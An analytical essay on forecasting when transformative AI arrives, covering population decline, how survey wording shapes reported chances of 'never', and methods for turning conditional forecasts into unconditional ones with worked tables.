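Faster computers let researchers run more experiments, which could offset a fall in the number of researchers. Suppose that research output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.9, multiplied by computing power raised to the power 0.1. If computing power grew by 10% a year, it would add about 1% a year to output, slightly more than the 0.9% lost if the number of researchers fell by 1% a year. But those gains depend on engineers, and a shrinking population will have fewer engineers and less money to spend on chips. Computing power could therefore offset population decline for decades, but probably not forever unless machines also took over the engineering.

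**Partial automation.** If machines did half of all research tasks at negligible cost, researchers could concentrate on the other half and get through twice as much. To offset a 1% yearly decline in the number of researchers, the share of tasks that still require people would have to shrink by 1% a year, from 100% now to 37% after a century. If automation stalled, it would raise the limit on research progress but not remove it. If automation never stalled, machines would eventually do all the work of human scientists, and an AI capable of that would come close to meeting Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Automation could therefore sustain research as the number of researchers fell, but mainly by leading to transformative AI.

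**High-fertility groups.** Some groups have many more children than average. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where fertility rates have been above seven children per woman in recent decades. Suppose that 1% of the world belonged to groups growing by 2% a year while everyone else declined by 1%. The total population would fall to about 40% of its starting size after 130 years and then grow again. Research would have no upper limit, provided that enough members of these groups became researchers.

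This recovery requires children to stay in the group and its birth rate to stay high for more than a century. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) shows that inherited differences in family size do not guarantee a recovery. If even the groups with the most children come to average fewer than two per woman, the population shrinks even as those groups become a larger share of it. Fertility trends since 1950 suggest this is possible, but a single group that remained an exception would be enough for the population to eventually grow again.

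### Population peaks and AI forecasts

Most current forecasts put transformative AI before the population peak. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Both dates fall before the earliest of these peaks, 2053 in the UN's low-birth-rate scenario. The researchers' date for full automation of labor is much later, 2116. If the population peaked at 9 billion in 2056 and then fell by 1% a year, it would be about 5 billion by 2116.

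Few forecasters know how much research AI requires, so a hazard is more useful than a fixed requirement. Suppose that the yearly chance of building transformative AI is proportional to research effort, which stays at today's level until the peak and then falls at a constant rate for ever. If h is today's hazard, the peak is T years away and the decline is n a year, the hazards add up to h(T + 1/n), and the probability that AI never arrives is

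exp(−h(T + 1/n))

| Average wait for AI at today's effort | Peak in 30 years, then a 1% yearly decline | Peak in 60 years, then a 0.5% yearly decline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |
| 50 years | 7% | 0.6% |
| 100 years | 27% | 7% |
| 500 years | 77% | 59% |

Anyone who expects transformative AI within a couple of decades can ignore population decline. It starts to matter if the wait is about 50 years, and for someone who thinks AI is centuries away, it could become the most likely reason that AI is never built.

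The table assumes that nothing ever offsets the decline. A forecaster who gave that assumption a one-in-ten chance of being true would divide each figure by ten, which leaves 0.7% for a 50-year wait and an early peak, and 2.7% for a 100-year wait. *With a Whimper* (Spears and Geruso, 2023) warns that a much smaller population could die out in a disaster that a larger one would survive. Population decline could therefore raise the extinction hazard while lowering the hazard of AI arriving, though only after a long time. At 1% a year, a population of 9 billion would take about 220 years to fall to 1 billion, roughly the number of survivors that nuclear winter modelling predicts for the largest war it considered.

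## How the wording of a question changes the reported chance of never

People who doubt that transformative AI will ever arrive may be thinking of impossibility, extinction, a collapse without recovery, a lasting ban or a shrinking population. Many surveyors tell respondents to ignore some of these. Two surveys can therefore report different chances of "never" even when their respondents believe the same things.

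### What surveyors told respondents to assume

A disruption clause tells respondents to assume that science continues without a catastrophe or major interruption. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used an early one in 2011, when they asked 35 people at a conference when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Müller and Bostrom, who quote that question, ruled out any "major negative disruption" to science in their own survey of 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), whose results Grace and colleagues later published, uses the same words before its HLMI question. Nearly all of its questions repeat those in the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys.

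Other surveys set no condition, including the poll at AI@50, the 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when "we will achieve Superintelligence", according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). AI Impacts left the condition out of its question on full automation of labor, and the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2026 AGI question mentions none.

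An October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews used the narrowest wording. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that respondents could answer that AGI cannot be built, which covers only impossibility and not other reasons it might never be built.

The table shows whether three events would count towards "never" on a literal reading of each question, if they came before AI.

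| Question | Condition | Extinction | Permanent ban on AI research | Endless population decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50 (2006) | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) | No global catastrophe halts progress | No | Yes | Yes |
| Müller and Bostrom (2012–13); AI Impacts on HLMI | No major negative disruption | No | Arguable | Probably |
| Etzioni (2016) | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
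| AI Impacts on full automation of labor | None | Yes | Yes, unless engineers already know how | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2026) | None mentioned | Yes, as "not by 2100" | Yes, as "not by 2100" | Yes, as "not by 2100" |
| Cybernews (2026) | Option covers only impossibility | No | No | No |

Suppose everyone in a group agrees on 100 equally likely futures. HLMI arrives in 86 and is impossible in 5. In the other 9 it would have arrived, but extinction or an unrecovered collapse prevents it in 2, a permanent ban in 4 and population decline in 3. If the question has no clause, the group should put the chance of never at 14%. With Sandberg and Bostrom's clause, the figure is 12%. With Müller and Bostrom's, it is 8% if people treat a ban as a disruption and 5% if they also treat population decline as one. Anyone who adds a separate chance of a ban to a survey figure needs to know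 whether the respondents had already included it.

### Is a ban a "major negative disruption"?

The clause doesn't define "major negative disruption", and a ban is the hardest case to classify. A worldwide treaty against advanced AI could leave physics, medicine and most of computer science untouched, so a literal reader could conclude that human scientific activity was continuing and that the forecast should include the chance of a ban. Another reader might think that closing down a whole field of research is obviously a major disruption. Respondents who would welcome a ban may also not think of it as negative. Sandberg and Bostrom's wording is clearer here, because few people would call a treaty a global catastrophe.

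Whether a war counts as a disruption can depend on how respondents read the question. A nuclear war that killed billions of people would count under any reading. But a war over Taiwan might leave nearly every university open while cutting off most of the best AI chips. Respondents thinking of science as a whole would not consider that a disruption, so they would include the war in their forecasts. Those thinking of AI laboratories would exclude it.

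A recession would mostly delay transformative AI, so whether respondents count it as an interruption barely affects the chance of never. Population decline is gradual, so a respondent who reads the question literally would include it in the forecast. For respondents who think AI is a century or more away, population decline could be the largest part of their reported chance of never.

The full-automation question has no such clause, but like the HLMI question, it concerns feasibility, not adoption. It therefore excludes any ban that governments impose after engineers work out how to build the machines.

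### How many people have answered "never"

When the AI@50 organizers asked about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, 41% answered "never". On the same day, they asked two related questions about understanding the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 89 people who answered the first, 21% said we will never understand the brain's basic operations that well, and of the 110 who answered the second, 14% said the same about its architecture. None of the three questions had a disruption clause, and all the answers came from people at one conference, so most of the difference between 14% and 41% probably comes from what the organizers asked about.

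Etzioni asked respondents when superintelligence would be achieved and gave them four answers to choose from. No one chose within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which is far more demanding than transformative AI. In the Cybernews poll, only 3.9% said AGI cannot be built, while 22.3% thought it already existed.

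Müller and Bostrom's "never" figures are easy to misread as predictions that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will never arrive. Their survey asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of existing, and respondents could tick "never" for each. Someone who ticked "never" for the 90% date meant that the probability would never reach 90%, which leaves a chance of more than 10% that HLMI never arrives.

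| Date requested | Ticked "never" | Chance of never implied by the tick |
|---|---|---|
| 10% probability | 2 people (1.2%) | More than 90% |
| 50% probability | 7 people (4.1%) | More than 50% |
| 90% probability | 28 people (16.5%) | More than 10% |

These ticks also put limits on the average chance of never among the 170 respondents, assuming that anyone who ticked the box for a lower probability also ticked it for the higher ones. Two people gave a chance above 90%, five gave between 50% and 90%, 21 gave between 10% and 50%, and the other 142 gave at most 10%. The average is therefore between about 4%, if everyone was at the bottom of their range, and about 18%, if everyone was at the top. Because of the clause, this range is mostly an estimate of the impossible share, and it is more informative than any of the three percentages alone.

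When Müller and Bostrom asked the same people which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who meant that literally should have ticked "never" for all three dates, but only two people ticked it for the 10% date. Perhaps some meant that no single method would be enough.

The 41% at AI@50 is best compared with 4.1%, since a person who picks "never" from a list presumably thinks it more likely than not. The clause about disruption could hardly explain this tenfold difference, because more than a third of the AI@50 participants would have had to believe that machines can simulate human intelligence but that some disruption will probably prevent it. Differences between the two groups seem more important. The AI@50 audience included veterans of the field's founding conference in 1956 and several theoreticians, whereas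 the largest group in Müller and Bostrom's survey had attended conferences devoted to building AGI. The AI@50 question was also about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, which is harder than the other survey's standard of doing most human jobs as well as a typical person.

### Leaving out the "never" answers

Müller and Bostrom excluded every "never" from their averages. They had little choice for the means, because an average that includes an infinite date is infinite. But the exclusion removes the people who expect AI latest. The next table shows the results if each "never" is counted as the year 5000, the latest year respondents could select, assuming that all 170 answered.

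| Date requested | Published mean | Mean with "never" as 5000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% probability | 2036 | 2071 |
| 50% probability | 2081 | 2201 |
| 90% probability | 2183 | 2647 |

The mean depends on an arbitrary choice of year to replace "never". If each "never" counted as 100 million years, the mean wait for a 90% probability would be about 16 million years.

"Never" answers are much less of a problem for medians than for means, because a median depends only on the order of the answers and "never" can go last. Leaving out the "never" answers still shifts the median. The published median for the 90% date, 2075, is the middle of the 142 answers that named a year. The middle of all 170 answers falls about 60% of the way through those 142, so the median should be somewhat later. For the 50% date, the middle moves only to about 52% of the way through, so the median would hardly change.

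Excluding people who answered "never" would have distorted the AI@50 results far more. Of the 123 participants, 19% expected machines to simulate human intelligence within 50 years. Without the 50 who said never, the share would be 32%.

Walsh repeated Müller and Bostrom's HLMI question in 2017 with a list of dates up to 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never". He does not report how many people chose "never". The median year for a 90% probability of HLMI was 2109 among AI researchers and 2118 among robotics researchers. Both years are later than the last date on his list, so they must depend on an assumption about when "after 2100" is.

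### "Never" as a hundred million years

AI Impacts kept "never" answers by converting them to numbers. In one of its two question forms, respondents typed the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% probability. According to Grace and colleagues, if a respondent wrote "never" or "infinity", the researchers entered 100,000,000 years in the 2023 survey, and in the 2022 survey they entered the highest number any other respondent had given.

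Very few respondents to the 2023 survey seem to have written "never". *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the data and published the raw averages. For a 90% probability of full automation of labor, the median answer was 100 years and the mean was about 1.01 million years. If every "never" was recorded as 100 million years, about 1% of respondents would have written it, or roughly four of the 390 or so who received the question in this form. For HLMI, the mean was 457,000 years, which implies about four people out of 860, or 0.5%. These are inferences from averages, and a few other very large answers could account for part of them. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 16.5% ticked a "never" box for the same probability. The gap is large enough that the box itself may have encouraged the answer, although researchers had also seen a decade of rapid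 progress between the surveys.

The next step of the analysis can remove a "never" answer. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three answers, and every gamma curve rises toward 100% over time. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% probability within 20 years, 50% within 50 years, and "never" for 90%. The best-fitting curve passes through the first two points, then reaches 90% after about 100 years and 99% after about 160, although the respondent thought there was more than a 10% chance that the event would never happen.

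For a strong doubter who gives a 10% probability within 30 years and "never" for the other two, the same method fits an almost flat curve, which is still at about 11% after 77 years and reaches only 70% after 100 million years. The fitting therefore preserves a large chance of never but can remove a moderate one.

Adamczewski noticed that in the worst fits, the gamma curve matched two of a person's answers and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. He replaced it with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast barely changed. This is good evidence that the choice of curve does not distort the survey's headline dates. It is weaker evidence about the chance of never, because so few respondents wrote "never". A better method would cap each respondent's curve below 100% and record the remainder as the chance of never.

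How researchers combine respondents' probability curves matters more. AI Impacts averages the probabilities at each date. If nine of ten people are certain AI will come by 2060 and the tenth is certain it never will, the average stays at 90% from 2060 on, while the median reaches 100% and doesn't reflect the tenth person's view. In Adamczewski's calculation, the average curve for full automation of labor doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority give it a low probability even centuries from now.

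Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He also merges the HLMI and full-automation answers, which gives a 20% probability by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The merged median does not show that a quarter of the experts gave at most 25% by 2103.

### Tasks, occupations and the missing clause

In every survey since the first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), AI Impacts has found a gap of more than 50 years between the forecast dates for HLMI (every task) and full automation of labor (every occupation). The latest edition, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the researchers analysed 1,580 responses and were unsure why the gap is so large, but thought differences in definition and wording might contribute.

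| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Disruptions would have to be implausibly likely or long for the disruption clause to explain the whole gap. The clause is a candidate because only the HLMI question has it, and people who allow for disruptions should expect AI later. If HLMI has a constant hazard, that hazard must be about 2.9% a year to give a 50% chance within 24 years, as in the 2023 forecast. To push the 50% date out to 93 years, permanent stops would also need a hazard of about 2.9% a year, so AI research would end for good before HLMI is built in about half of all futures. That hazard is about 30 times the one implied by Ord's estimates for all existential risks except AI combined.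 If the disruptions were all temporary, they would have to take up about three-quarters of the 93 years.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the median respondent gave this last occupation an even chance of being automated within 100 years and full automation an even chance within 90, while the median for those asked directly about HLMI was 40 years. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate may anchor on it when they estimate the date of full automation.

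The HLMI question, which assumes no major disruption, gets most of the attention. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. Many readers have therefore seen the HLMI forecast without being told about its assumption.

### Forecasts that somebody must settle

Most survey answers will never be judged right or wrong, but forecasting platforms and panels need rules for deciding what happened, and those rules also affect the reported chance of "never".

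In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A ban that lasted until then would make the answer no. Because the institute defines AGI as commercially available, a ban on selling it might be enough, even if a laboratory had built it. Extinction would leave no panel, so read literally the answer would again be no. The remaining 20% therefore includes both bans and extinction. The median date of 2050 assumes that the panel agrees in time, so forecasters do not have to imagine what would have happened without those events, as they would under a disruption clause.

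The institute's 2022 tournament also asked when advanced AI would arrive. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' 2046. A median date shows only that the typical forecaster sees about a 50% chance of AI by that year. Someone who gives 2060 may be certain that AI will come eventually, or may think there is a 40% chance that it never will.

The forecasting platform Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, and Metaculus's list of AGI questions (July 2026) gave October 2032. A system built in secret to evade a ban would not count until someone announced it. If humanity went extinct first, nobody would be left to settle the question or score the forecasts. Forecasters therefore can't improve their scores by allowing for extinction, so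 the published date may be closer to a forecast that assumes survival than the question's wording suggests.

### Experiments on wording

Comparing two surveys cannot isolate the effect of a disruption clause, because the respondents, the target and the year change along with the wording. An experiment avoids this by randomly assigning people to different versions of a question.

AI Impacts randomly assigns half of its survey respondents to give the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% probability, and the other half to give the probability of the event within fixed periods. In 2023 the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years for the first group and after 34 years for the second. A similar gap appeared in 2016, when the median respondent in the first group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and the median respondent in the second gave only a 30% chance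 over the same period. The second form has no way to answer "never", so someone who gives a 10% chance within 50 years may expect the event in 60 years, in 600, or not at all.

Answer formats can matter far more, as the Forecasting Research Institute found in 2023 when it asked the public about the chance of extinction. The median estimate was 5% among people who answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in odds. The second group had also seen the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning, so the scale, the examples or both could explain the difference. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less susceptible because of their quantitative training, but they have not tested this. The format could also matter in any survey that asks about small parts of "never". A forecaster who answers in whole percentages cannot enter a 0.1% chance that extinction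 comes first, and might round it to zero or 1%.

The comparison between HLMI and full automation of labor is also partly an experiment, since AI Impacts assigned many of its questions at random. But the definition, the clause and the preceding questions all differed between the two, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

To measure the clause's effect separately, researchers could use a single definition of AI and include the clause for a random half of respondents. Within each half, they could randomly assign people to questions about tasks or occupations, keeping the preceding questions the same for everyone. They should ask directly for the probability that the event never happens, because three points on a curve give a poor estimate of it. Another group could divide its answer among impossibility, extinction, collapse, a ban, population decline and arrival. This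 would provide useful detail, but listing ways to fail may lead people to give a higher total probability of never, so researchers would need to compare that total with the answers to the direct question.

If people's answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the experiment would need about 700 respondents with the clause and 700 without to reliably detect a three-point difference. The 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 would have been enough. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 6,300 in each group, or 12,600 in total, more than four times as many people as answered any part of that survey. Forecasters who expect AI within twenty years and think competing events are rare should give almost the same answer with or without the clause, so the experiment would be most informative among people with long timelines.

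The researchers should also ask respondents afterwards which events they had excluded from their forecasts. If both halves gave the same answers, respondents might have thought disruptions were unlikely to matter, skipped the clause, or assumed a peaceful future even without it. Asking about a ban, a recession and a war over Taiwan would show how they had understood "major negative disruption".

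## Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one

A forecast that assumes no disruption needs a correction to give the actual chance that transformative AI will arrive. Under the simplest assumptions, this means multiplying the chance of arrival at each date by the chance that nothing has permanently stopped the work by then. Knowing what the forecaster assumed is harder, because people can interpret "assume no disruption" in at least three ways.

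### Three readings of "assume no disruption"

Some respondents might exclude only the futures in which something stops research before AI arrives. Others might exclude every future with a catastrophe before a fixed date, such as 2100, even if the catastrophe came after AI arrived. Others might keep every future but imagine it without the disruptions, so that research continued.

The answers differ when disruption and AI progress are linked. Suppose countries race to build AI in 50 of 100 futures and proceed calmly in the other 50. In all 50 racing futures, AI would arrive in 2045 if nothing stopped it. But in 20 of them, a war ends research for good in 2035, and in another 10, AI arrives in 2045 and causes a catastrophe in 2060. Nothing goes wrong in the calm futures. AI arrives in 2090 in 30 of them and after 2100 in the other 20.

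| Assumption | Futures counted | AI by 2100 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stops the work before AI arrives | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| No catastrophe before 2100 | 70 | 50 | 71% |
| Disruptions removed from every future | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| None | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The war happens only in racing futures, where AI comes early, so discarding the futures with a war leaves too large a share of slow ones. Assuming no catastrophe before 2100 also discards ten futures in which AI arrived before the catastrophe.

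Each forecast needs a different correction to get back to 60%. Multiplying the 75% by the 80% chance that nothing stops the work first gives 60%. Multiplying the 71% by the 70% chance of a century without catastrophe gives only 50%, because this leaves out the 10 futures in which AI arrived before the catastrophe. Correcting the 80% requires knowing that AI would have arrived by 2100 in all 20 futures with a war if the war had not happened.

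If the date of AI is independent of the disruptions, assuming no catastrophe before 2100 gives the same forecast as removing the disruptions. Excluding only the futures in which a disruption stops the work before AI arrives gives an earlier forecast, because later arrivals are exposed to disruptions for longer. Suppose that without disruptions, AI would arrive after 10 years in half of all futures and after 100 years in the other half, and that each year has a 0.3% chance of a disruption that stops the work. Disruptions would stop it in 3% of the early futures and 26% of the late ones, so early arrivals would make up 57% of the remaining futures instead of 50%.

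Andersen and Keiding warn in *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multistate models* that quantities derived from hazards can be well defined mathematically without being equally meaningful in practice. Two of these readings select futures by later events, which a forecaster can't yet know, and the other describes a hypothetical world without disruptions. Even so, imagining that world is probably the most natural way to forecast under the usual clause, which sets no end date. The conversion below starts from such a forecast.

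### Weighting each date

Let g(s) be the rate at which AI arrives at time s in the conditional forecast. If stops are independent of AI progress, the unconditional probability of arrival by time t is

F_AI(t) = ∫₀ᵗ g(s) × exp(−∫₀ˢ h_stop(u) du) ds

The exponential is the probability that nothing has permanently stopped the work by time s. The full expression is the cumulative incidence of AI again, because g(s) equals the hazard of AI multiplied by the probability that AI would not have arrived by s in a world without stops.

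For a forecast with a few separate dates, the integral becomes a sum. Suppose a forecaster who assumes no disruption gives AI a 25% chance of arriving in 10 years, 25% in 20, 25% in 50 and 15% in 100, and a 10% chance of never arriving. The stop hazard is an illustrative 0.3% a year.

| Date AI would arrive | Conditional forecast | Chance nothing has stopped the work | AI arrives | Pre-empted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
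| 10 years | 25% | 97.0% | 24.3% | 0.7% |
| 20 years | 25% | 94.2% | 23.5% | 1.5% |
| 50 years | 25% | 86.1% | 21.5% | 3.5% |
| 100 years | 15% | 74.1% | 11.1% | 3.9% |
| Never | 10% | | | |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **80.4%** | **9.6%** |

The chance that AI arrives falls from 90% to 80.4%, and the chance that it never arrives rises from 10% to 19.6%. The added 9.6 points are futures in which a competing risk pre-empts AI. Arrivals at 100 years make up only a sixth of arrivals in the conditional forecast, but they account for about 40% of the pre-empted share.

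The average wait alone is enough to approximate this result. Among the futures where AI arrives, the average wait is 38.9 years, and 90% × e^(−0.003 × 38.9) is 80.1%. Using the median wait of 20 years would give 84.8%, which is too high because the median doesn't reflect how long the late arrivals take.

The correction can also move the median. In the conditional forecast, the chance that transformative AI has arrived reaches 50% at 20 years. After the correction, the chance by then is only 47.8%, so the median moves to 50 years. The shift is this large only because the forecast puts all arrivals at four dates. On a smooth curve, losing about two percentage points would usually move the median much less.

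The result depends on which dangers the hazard covers. A hazard of 0.3% a year would pre-empt transformative AI in 9.6% of futures. Ord's estimates for everything except AI total about 0.09% a year, which would reduce that share to 3.1%. McAleese uses Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 a century for all natural risks, which would reduce it to less than 0.004%. A hazard of 0.3% therefore makes sense only for someone who also sees a serious danger of a permanent ban or a collapse without recovery.

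### Counting a danger twice, or counting a delay as an end

The conversion should include only dangers that the forecaster left out. If the forecaster had already accounted for every danger, 80.4% would already be the unconditional probability, and applying the 0.3% hazard again would wrongly reduce it to 72.5%.

Double-counting only some of the risks is an easier mistake to make. Suppose that the 0.3% consists of 0.1% for catastrophes and 0.2% for permanent bans, and that the survey told respondents to assume only that no global catastrophe occurs. Respondents who followed the instruction literally have already allowed for bans. If their forecast had the same dates and probabilities as the one in the table, the reader should apply only the 0.1%, which gives an 86.6% chance of arrival.

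The hazard must also cover only permanent stops. Suppose that setbacks begin at a rate of 1% a year and that one in 21 proves permanent, as in the four-state example. Treating every setback as permanent would cut the chance of arrival from 90% to 63.8%, whereas counting only the permanent ones, a hazard of about 0.048% a year, would cut it to 88.4%. Temporary setbacks delay AI, which leaves more time for a permanent stop, but even a ten-year delay to every arrival date would lower the 88.4% by only about 0.4 points.

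### From a date given arrival

Forecasters sometimes give the chance that AI arrives before a certain year and, separately, the date they expect if it does. That date is conditional on AI arriving by the cutoff year, not on the absence of disruption. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question has this form. The median expert's conditional probabilities in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* can be made unconditional by multiplying each by the 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

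| Date | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the date by which the unconditional probability reaches 50%. The conditional curve is then at 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. Interpolating linearly between the experts' answers for 2050 and 2065 gives 2057 or 2058. In general, if q is the chance of arrival before the horizon, the unconditional median falls where the conditional curve reaches 0.5/q. If q is below 50%, there is no unconditional median before the horizon.

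The experts' unconditional median is therefore about seven years later than their conditional median of 2050. The two are easy to confuse because the institute's heading for the result refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and the condition appears only in the text below. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance of being met, and their conditional median was 2047, which implies an unconditional chance of about 40% by that year.

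A reader should not apply a stop hazard to these figures, because the remaining 20% already includes extinction and bans before 2100.

The 40% is approximate because multiplying a panel's median first answer by its median second answer can give a different result from multiplying each panelist's two answers and taking the median of the products, as it does in this hypothetical panel of three.

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Product |
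|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **25%** |

The two medians multiply to 40%, but the median panelist gives AGI a 25% chance by 2050. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the panelists who gave higher chances of arrival also gave earlier dates, in the same order. Many panelists probably did, so 40% may be about right. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and the two medians may come from people with different views. The institute could settle this by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

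### AI Futures and the fastest feasible path

AI Futures now assumes progress as fast as is technically feasible, and its forecasts show how much that condition can matter. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) predicted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. They define this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It would probably come before transformative AI.

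The last column of the table applies a stop hazard of 0.3% a year, assuming independence. Each forecast gives only three dates, so the column shows the lowest value the 90% could fall to, assuming every arrival is as late as those dates allow.

| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | 90% falls to no less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 89.4% |
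| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 87.0% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 84.6% |

Permanent stops hardly affect Kokotajlo's forecast, because it leaves little time for one to happen before the AI arrives. They affect Lifland's forecast more. His median is only about two years later, but his forecast gives a substantial chance that the Automated Coder takes decades.

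Temporary slowdowns could change these dates a great deal, and the condition excludes them too. An appendix to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the group considers its conditional forecast more informative than one that allows for slowdowns of various sizes. That choice is reasonable for people deciding whether a slowdown is necessary, because they need to know what would happen without one. A reader who wants a calendar date has to adjust the forecast for possible slowdowns. OpenAI's two-week pause in training in August was already a small departure from the condition.

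The change of condition also makes the group's older forecasts harder to compare with its newer ones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His August median was earlier still, at November 2027, but the group had clarified the condition in the meantime, so part of the difference could come from that clarification.

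By November the group's timelines were much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which they define as an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They attributed much of the change to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

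The Superhuman AI Researcher forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the same post calls for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. People convinced by the forecast may therefore work to bring about a slowdown, which would make its condition false.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work is built before 2028 if nobody slows down, and a 30% overall chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent this. If the 50% describes only the futures without a slowdown, the unconditional chance is 50% × 70%, or 35%. But if it describes what would happen across all futures if any slowdowns were removed, the answer depends on which futures have slowdowns. If slowdowns happen in half of the futures where such AI would otherwise be built before 2028 and in a tenth of the others, the overall chance of a slowdown is still 30%, but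 the chance of such AI before 2028 is 25%.

The effect on the probability that transformative AI is never built is much smaller. If one slowdown in 20 became a permanent ban, the 30% chance of a slowdown would add only 1.5 percentage points, or slightly less if some of those bans happened in futures where transformative AI is impossible anyway.

### When danger is greater in worlds where AI comes soon

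If stops are linked to the date of AI, each arrival date needs its own stop hazard, estimated for futures where AI would arrive on that date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warned that a chain of probabilities gives the wrong answer if its figures are unconditional. They expected war to become more likely as AGI approached. They thought Russia, for example, might expect to lose its export markets and military power if the United States built AGI, and might lash out before that happened.

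The next table uses the earlier forecast with arrivals at 10, 20, 50 and 100 years. It shows the effect of raising the stop hazard from 0.3% to 1% a year, first in the futures where AI would arrive within 20 years, then in those where it would take 50 or 100.

| Stop hazard | AI within 20 years | AI ever arrives | Pre-empted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% in every future | 47.8% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| 1% where AI would come soon, 0.3% elsewhere | 43.1% | 75.7% | 14.3% |
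| 1% where AI would come late, 0.3% elsewhere | 47.8% | 68.5% | 21.5% |

A forecaster who thinks an arms race brings both AI and war closer should therefore lower the near-term probability of transformative AI as well as the total probability. The same extra danger would prevent AI more often if it occurred in futures where AI develops slowly, because it would last longer. This could happen in a poor, unstable world that funds little research.

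Both cases assume that danger accumulates over time, as state hazard does. A ban that governments impose when transformative AI comes within reach would behave like step hazard, which does not grow with delay. If such a ban had a 5% chance of being permanent, whenever it was imposed, a forecaster should multiply every row of the original table by 0.95, which would lower the chance of arrival from 80.4% to 76.4%.

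Forecasters cannot tell from any record of arrivals and stops whether these links exist, so they have to state them as an assumption. They should calculate the result with and without them, because the difference may be larger than the effect of a small change in the hazard.

### Questions that would separate the two shares

Surveyors could avoid most of these conversions by asking each respondent for two forecasts, one for a world without interruptions and one for the actual world. They should first define transformative AI by what it can do, and count it as having arrived when the first such system exists, even if nobody is allowed to use it.

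| Question | What the answer provides |
|---|---|
| Imagine that AI research continues for 1,000 years at no less than today's level of effort, and that no catastrophe, ban or decline interrupts it. What is the probability that transformative AI still does not exist? | Impossible share |
| In that imagined world, what is the probability that it exists by 2040, 2050, 2100 and 2200? | Latent arrival curve |
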